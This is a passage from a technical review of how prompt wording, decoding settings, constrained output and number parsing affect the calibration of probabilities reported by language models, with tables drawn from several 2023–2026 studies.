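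There seems to be no published test of whether language models give more accurate small probabilities when they answer in odds or as "1 in N". A direct test would elicit probabilities for the same rare events as whole percentages, percentages with decimals, counts out of 10,000, and odds. Simulated worlds like those of Lee and colleagues would suit this test, because repeated runs give the true probability of each event.

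## Prompt wording and the context in which confidence is read

The words around a question can change a model's reported confidence even when the response scale stays the same. For a stated probability, those words are the request and anything the model writes before the number. For a token probability, they are the scoring context, which a researcher can change after the model has answered.

### One answer in three contexts

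Kim and Kang gave short factual questions from four datasets to five open chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They prompted each model for its best guess and the probability that the guess was correct. Keeping the guess and the stated probability fixed, they then computed the token probability of the answer in three contexts.

Their token score is the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, so long answers don't score lower just because they are long. A two-token answer with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 scores √(0.9 × 0.4), or 0.6. The table shows averages over the 20 combinations of model and dataset.

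| Readout | Average token score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated probability | – | 0.433 | 0.702 |
| Token score, bare question ending in "Answer:" | 0.149 | 0.309 | 0.568 |
| Token score, bare question, reply starting with "Answer:" | 0.185 | 0.297 | 0.549 |
| Token score, original prompt, reply starting with "Guess:" | 0.732 | 0.308 | 0.757 |

The average token score is almost five times as high after the original prompt as after the first bare question, but the ECE is nearly the same because the scores are too high after the original prompt and too low after the bare question by similar amounts. The difficulty of the questions therefore heavily affects which context gives the lower ECE. The original prompt gave the lower ECE in 8 of the 10 combinations where the model answered more than half of the questions correctly, and in none of those where it answered fewer than half correctly.

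Kim and Kang's main result is that the gap between the stated and token scores depends on the prompt. With the bare question, the two scores differed in ECE by 0.304 on average, and switching to the original prompt changed that gap by 0.287. For AUROC, the initial gap was 0.145 and the switch changed it by 0.189. Under each metric, the better score changed in 8 of the 20 combinations, counting only those where the 95% confidence intervals excluded a tie in both contexts. The shift was at least as large in four bigger models, up to 72 billion parameters, and smaller in models without post-training.

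A change of scale, such as doubling every score or stretching its log-odds, could explain the movement in ECE but not in AUROC, which depends only on the order of the scores. A rise in AUROC from 0.568 to 0.757 means that the right answer received the higher score in about 19 more of every 100 pairs of a right and a wrong answer.

In the measurement model, the context must therefore affect some answers more than others, as well as change the response function h. Recalibration confirms this. Even after Kim and Kang fitted a separate correction for each context, the Brier score was 0.196 with the bare question and 0.170 with the original prompt. Applying a correction fitted in one context to the other made the Brier score worse in all 20 combinations, by averages of 0.049 to 0.149 depending on the method and direction.

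### Which words make the difference

The original prompt differs from the bare question in several ways, so Kim and Kang added its parts one at a time. Each row of the next table adds a part to the prompt in the row above, and the reply always starts with "Guess:".

| Text in the prompt | Average token score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.229 | 0.611 |
| Instruction to give only a short guess | 0.582 | 0.719 |
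| Rest of the output template | 0.663 | 0.759 |
| Request for a probability | 0.732 | 0.757 |

The instruction to give a short guess changed both columns the most. Asking for a probability raised the average score by 7 points but barely changed the ranking. The size of each change depends on the order in which the parts are added, so these figures are not fixed shares of the total effect.

A likely explanation is that chat models often answer a bare question in a full sentence. When asked for the capital of France, a model with high confidence in Paris may still begin with "The capital", which leaves little probability for "Paris" as the first word. The token score then reflects the expected style of the reply as well as the model's confidence in the fact. Instructing the model to answer briefly removes much of this problem.

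Results for multiple-choice questions support this explanation. Even the simplest prompt for these questions asked for a single letter, and changing the context moved the ECE gap by 0.057 or less in four of the five models. In the fifth, Qwen3.5-9B, the gap moved by 0.148 on one dataset and 0.343 on the other.

The bare question is therefore a poor baseline for scoring short answers, and the main result depends partly on it. When Kim and Kang started from a prompt that asked only for a short guess, switching to the original prompt changed the ECE gap by 0.113 and the AUROC gap by 0.050. No combination still showed a clear change in which readout was better. But the average token score still rose from 0.562 to 0.732, which would matter to anyone who treats the score as a probability.

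Part of the remaining rise occurs because the models always took the most probable next token, so each answer was selected for having a high probability in the context that produced it. Kim and Kang also collected a second set of answers with the prompt that asked only for a short guess. Where a model's two answers to a question differed, the answer from the original prompt scored 0.318 higher than the other in the original context, but 0.121 lower after the short-guess instruction. A token score can therefore be high partly because the researcher scores the answer in the context where the model wrote it.

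### Confidence in supplied answers

Stated probabilities have a similar weakness. Kim and Kang placed an answer they had chosen after "Guess:" and let the model write only the probability. Reinserting a model's own answer changed its average confidence by at most 2.2 points in any combination, so the procedure itself had little effect.

The wording of a correct answer mattered more. The trivia dataset lists several accepted forms of each answer, and the models gave the main form 11.4 points more confidence than the first alternative listed. The main form matched the models' own correct answers in 77% of cases and the alternative did in only 18%, so models seem to be more confident in wording they would have used themselves. Some of the difference may reflect real doubt about whether an unfamiliar name refers to the same thing, and that part would not be an elicitation artifact.

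Kim and Kang also compared models' confidence in the correct answer with their confidence in a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. Confidence in the correct answer was only 5.6 points higher on average. In 46% of pairs the two answers received the same confidence, and in 22% the wrong answer received more. The models themselves answered only 23.6% of these questions correctly, so a small difference is unsurprising.

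The level of confidence is harder to justify. The wrong answers received about 76% on average, which implies about 82% for the correct ones. At most one answer in each pair can be right, so the two probabilities should add up to no more than 100%, but their sum averaged roughly 158%. The suggestibility that Wang and Stengel-Eskin describe, a tendency to rate a claim higher because it appears in the prompt, would produce this pattern.

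The models assigned only 18% confidence to answers taken from unrelated questions, though mostly on easier questions. Stated confidence may therefore depend more on whether an answer is plausible for the question than on whether it is correct.

Models gave their own wrong answers 4.4 points more confidence than another model's wrong answers, and about as much as the correct ones. This is weaker evidence of an artifact. A model should rate its own wrong answer above other wrong answers if its underlying probability for that answer is higher, and Kim and Kang did not tell the models who had written each answer.

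### Why earlier studies disagreed

These results help explain a dispute about whether stated or token probabilities are better calibrated. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) found that, in models including ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude, stated probabilities were usually better calibrated than the models' "conditional probabilities", often halving the ECE. *Are Large Language Models More Honest in Their Probabilistic or Verbalized Confidence?* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2024) found that token probabilities were generally more accurate. *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) found that agreement among sampled answers worked better than stated confidence.

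The three studies measured different things. According to Kim and Kang, who reviewed the methods of 12 such comparisons, Tian and colleagues had no access to token probabilities and estimated them from ten sampled answers, so in this report's terms Tian and colleagues compared stated probabilities with sampled frequencies. Xiong and colleagues also used sampled frequencies, but their prompt asked for reasoning and a confidence rating along with each answer.

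Ni and colleagues read token probabilities under a prompt that also asked the model to say whether it was certain. They needed a validation set from the same subject area to choose the threshold above which an answer counted as confident. A threshold chosen this way can work well if the scores rank correct answers above incorrect ones, even if they are far from the observed frequencies, so the result is closer to a finding about discrimination than about calibration.

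Even on a single dataset, the choice of metric can change whether the token score or the stated probability looks better. In Kim and Kang's averages, the token score had the lower ECE in every context, but the stated probability had the higher AUROC with the bare question. With the original prompt, the token score had the higher AUROC as well.

The ECE gap also depends on the rule for marking answers. A stricter rule lowered accuracy by about 11 points and moved the gap by 0.181 with the bare question, but by only 0.005 with the original prompt. With the bare question, token scores were mostly below accuracy and stated probabilities were above it, so lower accuracy reduced the calibration error of the token scores and increased that of the stated probabilities. With the original prompt, both were too high, so both errors increased.

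The effects of measurement choices are large enough to produce the disagreement, but this does not show that they did. Kim and Kang tested small open models and did not rerun the earlier studies with their contexts swapped. Context also cannot fully explain the disagreement, because Tian and colleagues and Xiong and colleagues both used sampled frequencies and still reached opposite conclusions.

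A newer comparison seems to contradict Kim and Kang on how wording affects token probabilities. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, reworded the prompts for nine models and measured how much each confidence score varied for the same question. Stated confidence varied the most, more than token probabilities did. For one GPT-4o answer, stated confidence ranged from 5% to 95% while the token score stayed between 0.80 and 1.00.

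The two results are compatible because all ten of Xia and colleagues' answer prompts asked for brevity, and so left out the change that had the largest effect in Kim and Kang's study. The seven prompts for stated confidence varied more, with three numerical scales, different words such as "certainty" and "probability", and verbal answers such as "Almost certain".

A stable score can still be wrong. One of the models stated at least 80% confidence in an incorrect answer under every wording. Xia and colleagues also found that Platt scaling made token scores more stable, but partly because it squeezed them into a narrow range, and even a method that always reported 50% would be perfectly stable.

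### Asking for several estimates

A prompt can also ask for several possible answers, with a probability for each. Xiong and colleagues found that this reduced calibration error, but Tian and colleagues found that, with GPT-4, asking for four answers instead of one lowered the ECE on two datasets and raised it on a third.

The five weighted estimates in Jhang's *Hearsay or Fact?* all concern the probability of a single statement. The tests used everyday situations in which a new sentence makes a statement more or less likely. For example, wet ground and umbrellas suggest rain, but news of a nearby water-splashing festival should weaken that conclusion. Jhang asked for the probability before and after the new sentence in separate conversations and measured how far the probability moved in the expected direction.

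The table compares the drop in extreme answers with the change in movement for seven of the 15 set-ups. Extreme answers are those at or below 5% or at or above 95%, and movement is in percentage points.

| Model | Extreme answers, one estimate | Extreme answers, five estimates | Movement, one estimate | Change with five estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2-7B | 42.0% | 4.9% | 20.0 | −13.7 |
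| Qwen3-8B | 29.6% | 4.3% | 18.6 | −7.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 14.4% | 4.2% | 17.6 | −2.3 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 25.2% | 14.4% | 25.3 | −2.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 24.0% | 17.5% | 22.0 | +0.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, low reasoning | 38.8% | 22.5% | 26.6 | −2.5 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, high reasoning | 32.3% | 23.3% | 28.3 | −3.7 |

OLMo-2-7B lost about two-thirds of its response to evidence, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 lost none. Averaging caused some of the losses, because unlikely estimates pull the result toward the middle. Using only the highest-weighted estimate turned GPT-OSS-120B's loss of 2.3 points into a gain of 1.7, but made OLMo-2-7B's loss slightly larger. OLMo-2-7B's estimates themselves must therefore have responded less to the evidence.

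Jhang could not tell which format was better calibrated, because the situations had no known probabilities. A drop in extreme answers can improve calibration or worsen it. Suppose a model reports 98% for every event in a set, and a new format changes each report to 85%. The share of extreme answers falls from 100% to zero, however many of the events happen. If 85% of them happen, the change removes a 13-point error and lowers the Brier score by 0.017. If 98% happen, it creates a 13-point error and raises the Brier score by the same amount.

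Jhang's *Multi-Estimate Elicitation* used problems with known answers. Some required Bayes' rule, while others gave either the success rates or the equivalent failure rates of two groups and asked for the overall chance of success. The table shows average errors in percentage points for four models.

| Request | Error, Bayes' rule | Error, success and failure rates | Difference between the two wordings |
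|---|---|---|---|
| One estimate | 5.05 | 7.89 | 9.22 |
| Arithmetic first, then one estimate | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Five estimates | 7.75 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Five estimates with weights | 10.51 | 2.13 | 4.04 |

Asking for five weighted estimates doubled the error on the Bayes' rule problems but reduced it on the success-rate problems. That reduction came almost entirely from Gemma 4 26B, whose error fell by 31.5 points. The other three models' errors rose by an average of 2.8 points.

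Asking for weights added 2.75 points to the error on Bayes' rule, whereas using the weights to average a given set of estimates changed the error by only 0.05 points. The request therefore made the model's estimates themselves worse. Telling models to make their probabilities add up to 100% also increased the error on questions with three possible outcomes. The average error was 8.7 points with this instruction, and 7.4 points when researchers left it out and rescaled the answers afterwards.

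Other tests showed equally mixed effects. In one, Jhang told models that an outcome had happened and then asked how likely it was, so the correct answer was 100%. Asking for five estimates moved GPT-OSS-120B's answers 10.7 points further from 100%, but moved those of Claude Sonnet 5.5 about 4 points closer. In another, models saw an irrelevant random number before estimating a quantity. Asking for five estimates greatly reduced the number's influence on Qwen3-8B but increased it on GPT-OSS-120B.

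### When the prompt changes the judgment

Jhang's arithmetic prompt is a clear case of a request that changes the judgment b itself. It almost certainly reduced the error by getting the models to do a calculation they had skipped or got wrong, rather than by helping them express an estimate they already had.

Even brief reasoning can have this effect. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang asked GPT-4.1 mini to write two to four sentences before giving its probability. Changes in that probability then distinguished sentences that should raise it from those that should lower it with an AUROC of 0.920, compared with 0.863 without the reasoning.

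Wording can also change the evidence a prompt provides. Jhang introduced the same new sentence with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". The second version moved the probability 2.0 to 8.9 points less in 13 of the 15 set-ups. In one item about college football players, Gemma 4 26B's probability fell from 80% to 0% when the prompt stated as fact that the players were all 10 years old, but rose to 100% when the prompt said that "someone said" so. Hearsay is weaker evidence than an established fact, and this claim contradicted the rest of the scene. A researcher who treated the two prompts as equivalent would mistake a reasonable difference in judgment for an artifact.

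Kim and Kang's experiment is less vulnerable to this problem because the models wrote no reasoning before the answer, and an instruction to keep a guess short is not evidence about whether the guess is right. However, the experiment fixes only the answer, not the model's assessment of it, so the prompt could still affect how the model processes the question. The change in ranking is consistent with both this explanation and an effect of expected writing style.

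The behavioural definition counts an error as genuine miscalibration only if it persists across reasonable ways of asking. This excludes an error that disappears when the model does the arithmetic first, even though someone who gets a probability wrong by skipping the arithmetic has still misjudged it. Reports are therefore more informative if they separate errors that extra reasoning removes from errors that a change of format removes.

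One way to separate them would be to let a model reason about a question once, keep that text fixed, and then ask for the probability in several formats. Differences in the written reasoning could not explain any systematic difference between formats, although the model could still reason further internally in response to the final request.

Researchers would also need to repeat each request to measure the noise. When Jhang used the same prompt twice to ask for a single estimate, the two answers differed by an average of 9.6 points for Qwen3-8B and 2.3 points for GPT-6.1 Sol. A seven-point difference between two formats on one question would therefore be normal for Qwen3-8B but large for GPT-6.1 Sol.

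## Decoding, constrained output and number extraction

The reported number depends not only on the prompt and the response scale but also on how software chooses tokens from the model's output distribution and how a parser finds the probability in the resulting text. Either step can change the reported number while the model's judgment stays the same.

### Temperature

Before drawing a token, the software usually adjusts the output distribution with a setting called temperature, T. It raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

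p′ᵢ = pᵢ^(1/T) / Σⱼ pⱼ^(1/T)

A temperature of 1 leaves the token probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures favour the most probable tokens, and a temperature of 0 means greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. With only two options, the formula divides the log-odds by the temperature T. The table shows how this changes the probability of the less likely option.

| Token probability | T = 0.5 | T = 1 | T = 1.5 | T = 2 |
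|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.3% | 5% | 12.3% | 18.7% |
| 3% | 0.1% | 3% | 9.0% | 15.0% |

A sampling temperature other than 1 distorts how often a model gives each answer. Suppose a model gives "yes" a token probability of 3% on a set of questions, and 3% of those events happen. At a temperature of about 1.6, the model would answer "yes" in 10% of runs. A researcher who used that share as the forecast would measure an error of seven percentage points, caused entirely by the temperature.

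Studies sample at different temperatures. One baseline in *CaliDist* (2026) takes 15 runs at a temperature of 1.5, so an answer that appears 12 times gets a confidence of 80%. *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers* (Cook and Song, 2026) takes 10 runs at 0.5. With only two possible answers, a sampled frequency of 80% would correspond to a token probability of 89% at a temperature of 1.5 and 67% at 0.5. This conversion works only for one-token answers. When a model reasons before it answers, temperature affects every token of the reasoning, and no simple formula undoes the effect.

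Temperature affects stated probabilities less directly, because it only changes which number the model writes. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, tested a small forecasting model, Eternis-Forecaster 8B, on 296 questions at ten temperatures from 0.2 to 2, with ten runs per question. As temperature rose, the share of runs that gave a question's most common answer fell from 66% to 30%. The average stated probability stayed near 50%, and accuracy stayed near 37% up to a temperature of 1.6.

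Temperature therefore did not cause the model's overconfidence of about 13 points. Confidence estimates based on sampled frequencies would have varied more with temperature. If the most common answers were right about as often as the average run, these estimates would have looked overconfident by almost 30 points at the lowest temperature and roughly calibrated at the highest.

*Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) found that, for most models grading other models' answers, ECE was highest at a temperature of 0 and lowest at 0.7. The high ECE at 0 is unsurprising for methods that rely on repeated runs, because greedy decoding gives nearly the same output every time and almost every answer therefore gets a sampled frequency of 100%.

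### Answers that never appear

Many systems also discard unlikely tokens before drawing one. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens. Nucleus sampling, or top-p, keeps the fewest top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. In a separate test on maths problems, Sarfati and colleagues used a top-k of 20 and a top-p of 0.8.

Suppose four one-token answers have probabilities of 50%, 30%, 15% and 5%. A top-p of 0.8 keeps only the first two, which together reach the threshold, and rescales them to 62.5% and 37.5%. The other two never appear in any number of samples.

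Even without truncation, a small sample provides little information about rare answers. If an answer has probability q, the chance that n independent runs all miss it is (1 − q)ⁿ. This falls below 5% only when q exceeds about 3/n, so zero appearances in n runs are compatible with a probability of up to about 3/n. This limit is about 6% for 50 runs and 1% for 300. For ten runs, the exact limit is 26%.

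When the software truncates the token distribution, this limit applies only to the truncated distribution. With a top-p of 0.8, an answer with a token probability of almost 20% could fail to appear even once in a million runs.

Sarfati and colleagues found such missing answers with a larger version of their model. They made it answer without reasoning and read the token probabilities of the possible answers. These probabilities closely matched the sampled frequencies (a correlation of 0.982), but some plausible answers that had not appeared in any of 50 runs also received probability.

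Sampling can also make it harder to tell right answers from wrong ones. Cook and Song asked open models to classify texts from five datasets with between 3 and 151 labels. Averaged over nine models, the sampled frequency from ten runs had an AUROC of 0.569, while scores based on the token probabilities of the full labels reached 0.764 with almost the same accuracy.

The low temperature and the small number of runs probably both contributed. At a temperature of 0.5, a label with a token probability of 90%, whose only rival has 10%, would appear in 98.8% of runs. All ten runs would produce that label about 88% of the time, for a sampled frequency of 100%. A label with a token probability of 99% would nearly always get 100% too, so the method would rarely distinguish the two.

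### The most likely number and the average number

When a model states a probability, it has a distribution over the numbers it could write. Suppose the model is about to write a percentage, and the tokens "1", "5" and "10" have probabilities of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20. The mean is 0.45 × 1 + 0.35 × 5 + 0.20 × 10, or 4.2%, but greedy decoding gives 1% every time.

| Decoding | Average reported probability |
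|---|---|
| Greedy | 1.0% |
| T = 1, top-p of 0.8 | 2.8% |
| T = 0.5 | 3.3% |
| T = 1 | 4.2% |
| T = 2 | 4.7% |

If such events happen 3% of the time, the decoding settings determine whether the model looks underconfident or overconfident about them. The mean is the better forecast if the spread reflects the model's uncertainty about the right number. But the spread may partly reflect a preference for round numbers, and averaging would not remove the effect of that preference. Replacing greedy reports with means will usually move extreme reports toward 50%, as does averaging Jhang's five estimates.

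In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) tested a version of this averaging. On one dataset of film reviews, Qwen3-32B stated only eight different confidence values, and more than half of them were 95%. Their method weights each possible digit by its token probability:

confidence = Σ 10d × P(tens digit = d) + Σ d × P(units digit = d)

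Each sum runs over the digits 0 to 9. The formula treats the two digits as independent, which is a simplification. Suppose a model would write 95 with probability 0.6 and 80 with probability 0.4, so the true mean is 89. If it writes 95, the tens digit contributes 86, but the available probabilities for the units digit are conditional on a tens digit of 9, so the units digit contributes 5 and the estimate is 91. Merdjanovska and colleagues accept this error because the tens digit matters most, and because the exact calculation would need an extra run of the model for each possible tens digit.

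The shortcut could cause much larger errors for small probabilities. In the earlier example, suppose the model writes one digit per token, so that "10" becomes "1" followed by "0". The first digit is then 1 with probability 0.65 and 5 with probability 0.35. If the formula treats that digit as the tens digit, the result is at least 24%, although the mean is 4.2%. Writing every answer with two digits, such as "05", would avoid the error.

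The next table compares the methods on Qwen3-32B, with results averaged over four datasets. AUARC is the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, which shows how accurate the remaining answers are as a user rejects more of the least confident ones. The last column shows how many answers have one of the five most common confidence values.

| Confidence measure | AUARC, linear | AUARC, stepwise | Share of top five values |
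|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled frequency, four runs | 0.808 | 0.683 | 100% |
| Stated probability | 0.758 | 0.713 | 92% |
| Stated probability, two guesses requested | 0.757 | 0.731 | 93% |
| Mean of stated probabilities over several runs | 0.741 | 0.734 | 45% |
| Token probability of the label | 0.723 | 0.723 | 0% |
| Stated probability, weighted digits | – | 0.736 | 1% |

Weighting the digits raised the stepwise AUARC from 0.713 to 0.736 and the AUROC from 0.661 to 0.670, but ECE barely changed, from 0.235 to 0.234. Reporting one number instead of the average therefore reduced discrimination somewhat but accounted for almost none of the calibration error. These were confidence ratings for the model's own answers, so the result may not apply to forecasts of rare events.

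*ConfTuner* (2025) uses the same information during training, by computing the model's distribution over a fixed set of confidence tokens.

The two AUARC columns differ because sparse confidence values leave gaps in the curve. On the film reviews, rejecting 23.6% of the answers gave an accuracy of 97.9% and rejecting 39.7% gave 98.7%, but no confidence threshold fell in between. Linear interpolation draws a straight line across each gap, while stepwise interpolation keeps the accuracy constant until the next threshold.

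Straight-line interpolation can inflate AUARC when many answers have the same confidence. Suppose a method gives every answer the same confidence, and 70% of the answers are right. By convention, the curve ends at 100% accuracy when the user has rejected everything. A straight line from 70% to 100% gives an AUARC of 0.85, although the confidence scores don't help identify the right answers. Stepwise interpolation gives 0.70. Sampled frequencies from four runs have few possible values and many ties, which explains why they fall from first place with straight-line interpolation to last with stepwise interpolation among the five methods that Merdjanovska and colleagues ranked both ways.

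### Forcing the output into a format

Developers often need a model's output in a fixed format, such as JSON, a standard notation for structured data. Constrained decoding guarantees the format by masking, or setting the probability of every token that would break the format to zero, and then rescaling the probabilities of the remaining tokens. This rescaling is called local renormalization because each step considers only the next token and ignores the total probability of all valid ways to finish the output.

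*Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (Dang, Song and colleagues, 2026) shows the resulting distortion with a small example. A model writes three digits, each 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the format requires exactly one 1. The valid sequences, 001, 010 and 100, are equally likely in the original model, so each should have a probability of 1/3.

With local renormalization, the first digit is still 0 or 1 with equal probability, since either can lead to a valid sequence. If it is 1, the other two digits must be 0, so 100 gets probability 1/2. If it is 0, the second digit can be 0 or 1, so 001 and 010 get 1/4 each. In general, the procedure divides a valid sequence's original probability by the share of probability on allowed tokens at each step, so sequences that pass through steps with small shares gain the most.

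A similar effect could distort a stated probability. As a hypothetical example, suppose a format allows only multiples of ten, and the model writes one digit per token. Without the constraint, it would write "3" with probability 0.80, "10" with 0.15 and "0" with 0.05. The mask allows "3" as a first digit because 30 is a permitted value, but the model must then add "0", so a forecast of 3% becomes 30% in four runs out of five. Sampling only from complete valid answers would give 10% about three-quarters of the time and 0% otherwise. A prompt that listed the permitted values would make the problem less likely.

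Researchers disagree about how much constrained decoding harms answers in practice. In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026) argue that the harm is greatest when the model gives little probability to valid tokens. In one example, they asked a model to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and answer in JSON. With ordinary constrained decoding, the model gave the wrong answer, 27, with a token probability of 0.46. When it wrote an unconstrained draft before the JSON, it gave the right answer, 14, with a probability close to 1. Across six models and four datasets, drafting first raised average accuracy from 32.9% to 43.5%.

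A draft also lets the model calculate before it answers. The wrong answer, 27, is the value of 2x − 1, an intermediate step in the solution, so some of the improvement probably comes from extra reasoning rather than from a less distorted distribution.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) similarly object in *Constrained Decoding* that earlier comparisons often changed the prompt or output format along with the constraint. They held the prompt and format fixed and found that constrained decoding generally matched or beat free decoding across eleven open models. The most consistent gains, of up to 17.4%, came from constraints that ruled out impossible answers. For example, one puzzle asked for the last letters of four words, and the constraint required exactly four letters.

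Nguyen and colleagues also prove that, with the prompt and reasoning held fixed, constraints cannot reduce expected accuracy if the right answer satisfies them. At each step, the constraint divides the probability of a valid answer by a number no greater than 1, so that probability cannot fall.

This proof is compatible with the distortion that Dang and colleagues describe. In the three-digit example, every valid sequence starts with a probability of 1/8. The constraint raises all of these probabilities, but it raises that of 100 twice as much as the others. A constraint can thus make a correct answer more likely and still give the wrong relative probabilities. For a task with one right answer, making that answer more likely may be all that matters, but a calibration study also needs the relative probabilities to be right.

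Neither Reddy and colleagues nor Nguyen and colleagues measured calibration. The closest evidence comes from Cook and Song, who computed label probabilities both by renormalizing at each token and by scoring every complete label and renormalizing once at the end. Both methods had an average ECE of 0.223 and a Brier score of 0.232, so local renormalization made no measurable difference on average. The prompts specified the permitted labels, which probably left little probability on invalid tokens.

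Cook and Song did not constrain the confidence numbers that models wrote, and no other study seems to have measured how constraints change stated probabilities. The idea that constraints could distort these probabilities is an inference from how masking works.

Whether to renormalize matters much more than how. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested small open models on multiple-choice questions. They calculated ECE first with the raw token probability of the chosen letter, then with that probability divided by the total for all the valid letters. Across 125 combinations of model, dataset and prompt, normalizing changed ECE by an average of 0.149. In the most extreme case, ECE was 0.891 with the raw probability and 0.066 with the normalized one. As with Kim and Kang's bare questions, a low raw probability may only reflect how the model was likely to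 begin its reply.

The average change fell to 0.114 when Karmakar and Chatterjee corrected their analysis, which had used one rule to identify the model's answer and another to decide whether it was correct.

### Reading the number from the text

A parser can misread a good answer. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) had models play a game in which an adviser sees a number between 0 and 1 and sends a message about it to someone with slightly different interests. Economic theory predicts that the adviser will reveal only which of several intervals contains the number. The researchers planned to take the first number in each message and convert it to an estimate with a single fitted line.

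That worked when the messages were single numbers. But when the prompt specified how many intervals to expect, some models replied with an interval. The parser read "Interval 7" as 7.0, and an interval from 0.51 to 0.74 as 0.51. In one condition, 80% of GPT-5.5's messages gave the theoretically correct intervals, but the analysis assigned them an information score of 0.170, on a scale where 1 means full disclosure. A corrected parser that handled each type of message separately gave a score of 0.540, close to the theoretical value of 0.529.

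Hasani Balyani and colleagues note that no check inside the original analysis could have revealed the error. They confirmed the correction by comparing the intervals in the messages with the theoretical ones, without any fitted conversion.

A parser that takes the first number in a forecast would read "between 5% and 10%" as 5% and "1 in 20" as 1. If it were also written for a scale from 0 to 1, it could read "0.5%" as 0.5, which is a hundred times too high. A few such errors could dominate the average for a set of rare events.

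Software can also misread the answer itself. The scorer in Cacioli's study missed many correct answers, and Karmakar and Chatterjee found a similar fault in their own results for ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice science questions. With four ordinary prompts, the average accuracy of five models ranged from 70.5% to 89.7%. When a fifth prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, accuracy fell to between 9.8% and 19.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

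The scoring rule counted an answer as correct only if the output, or its last non-empty line, began with the right letter. Models that reasoned first often gave the letter in the middle of a sentence. Karmakar and Chatterjee rescored the same outputs in two ways.

| Scoring method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Ordinary prompts, original rule | 79.6% |
| Reasoning prompt, original rule | 14.2% |
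| Reasoning prompt, search for phrases such as "Final answer" | 75.5% |
| Reasoning prompt, constrained choice of letter added after the reasoning | 80.8% |

If a model had stated 80% confidence in every answer, the original rule would have made it look overconfident by about 66 points, while the last method would have shown it to be almost perfectly calibrated. The last method also uses constrained decoding, but only after the model has finished reasoning.

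Some replies contain no number that the parser can use. With one prompt, Karmakar and Chatterjee could extract a confidence rating from only 0.2% of Mistral-7B's replies on a film review dataset, although the same model gave usable ratings with most other prompts. Their parser accepts percentages, decimals and phrases such as "75 out of 100", and drops replies with several values. If a model tends to use ranges or "1 in 500" for rare events, such a parser would remove the forecasts needed to study small probabilities.

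Researchers also differ in how they treat failed replies. Karmakar and Chatterjee exclude them when they calculate the calibration of stated probabilities. Cook and Song count an unreadable answer as wrong and an unreadable confidence rating as 100%. If 5% of replies had both problems, this rule could raise ECE by as much as 0.05. The models in their study rarely failed, so the effect there was probably small.

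How failed replies are counted can also reverse an accuracy comparison. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) compared a prompt for stated probabilities with one for token probabilities on questions in African languages. The prompt for stated probabilities was less accurate when failed replies counted as wrong, but slightly more accurate on the questions where both prompts gave readable answers. Its ECE was still higher on those questions, at 0.561 against 0.429, so failed replies could not explain the difference in calibration.

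## Compression in forecasts: noise, caution and recalibration

Even when software extracts the right number, a model's forecasts can be closer to 50% than the observed frequencies are. Some researchers attribute this compression to excessive caution, but random variation between runs can produce a similar pattern. Pushing forecasts toward 0% or 100% to correct the compression has improved one system's forecasts and worsened another's.

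### How noise imitates bias

Probabilities stop at 0% and 100%, so near either end noise can push a report much further toward the middle than away from it. Suppose a model's underlying estimate for an event is 2%, and its reports vary around that with a standard deviation of 1 in log-odds. A report one standard deviation too high is 5.3%, and one that is equally too low is 0.7%. The median report is still 2%, but the average is 3.1%.

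| Judgment | Average report, noise of 1 | Average report, noise of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 3.1% | 7.3% |
| 20% | 23.9% | 30.0% |
| 50% | 50.0% | 50.0% |

The averages look compressed even though the noise is equally likely to push a report up or down. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012) uses a similar idea to explain several biases in human judgment. It assumes that people reason according to probability theory but with random error.

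Whether noise looks like compression depends on how the analyst groups the data. The psychologists Ido Erev, Thomas Wallsten and David Budescu showed in 1994 that the same judgments can look underconfident when grouped by true probability and overconfident when grouped by reported probability. For example, a hypothetical forecaster might judge 1,600 events, half with a 10% chance of happening and half with a 90% chance, and report the wrong one of those two probabilities for one event in eight.

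| | Reported 10% | Reported 90% |
|---|---|---|
| True chance 10% | 700 | 100 |
| True chance 90% | 100 | 700 |

For events with a 10% chance, the forecaster reports 20% on average and so looks too cautious. But the 800 events reported at 10% include 700 unlikely ones, of which about 70 happen, and 100 likely ones, of which about 90 happen. That makes 160 events, or 20%, so the forecaster looks overconfident when events are grouped by the reported probability.

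Calibration curves group events by reported probability. In a balanced set of questions, noise therefore makes single forecasts look overconfident rather than compressed. Lee and colleagues instead grouped their simulated disasters by true probability, so noise alone would make forecasts of rare events in their data look too high.

### What averaging removes

Repeated runs give an estimate of the noise. If runs on the same question have variance s², averaging n independent runs lowers the expected Brier score by s²(1 − 1/n). *AIA Forecaster* describes a system in which several agents search the news and forecast independently. On questions from ForecastBench, a single forecast had a Brier score of 0.1182 and the mean of ten had 0.1140, which implies a typical standard deviation between runs of about 7 percentage points. For GPT-5.1 with web search, *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*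 reports 0.1517 for one run and 0.1417 for the mean of ten, which implies about 10.5 points.

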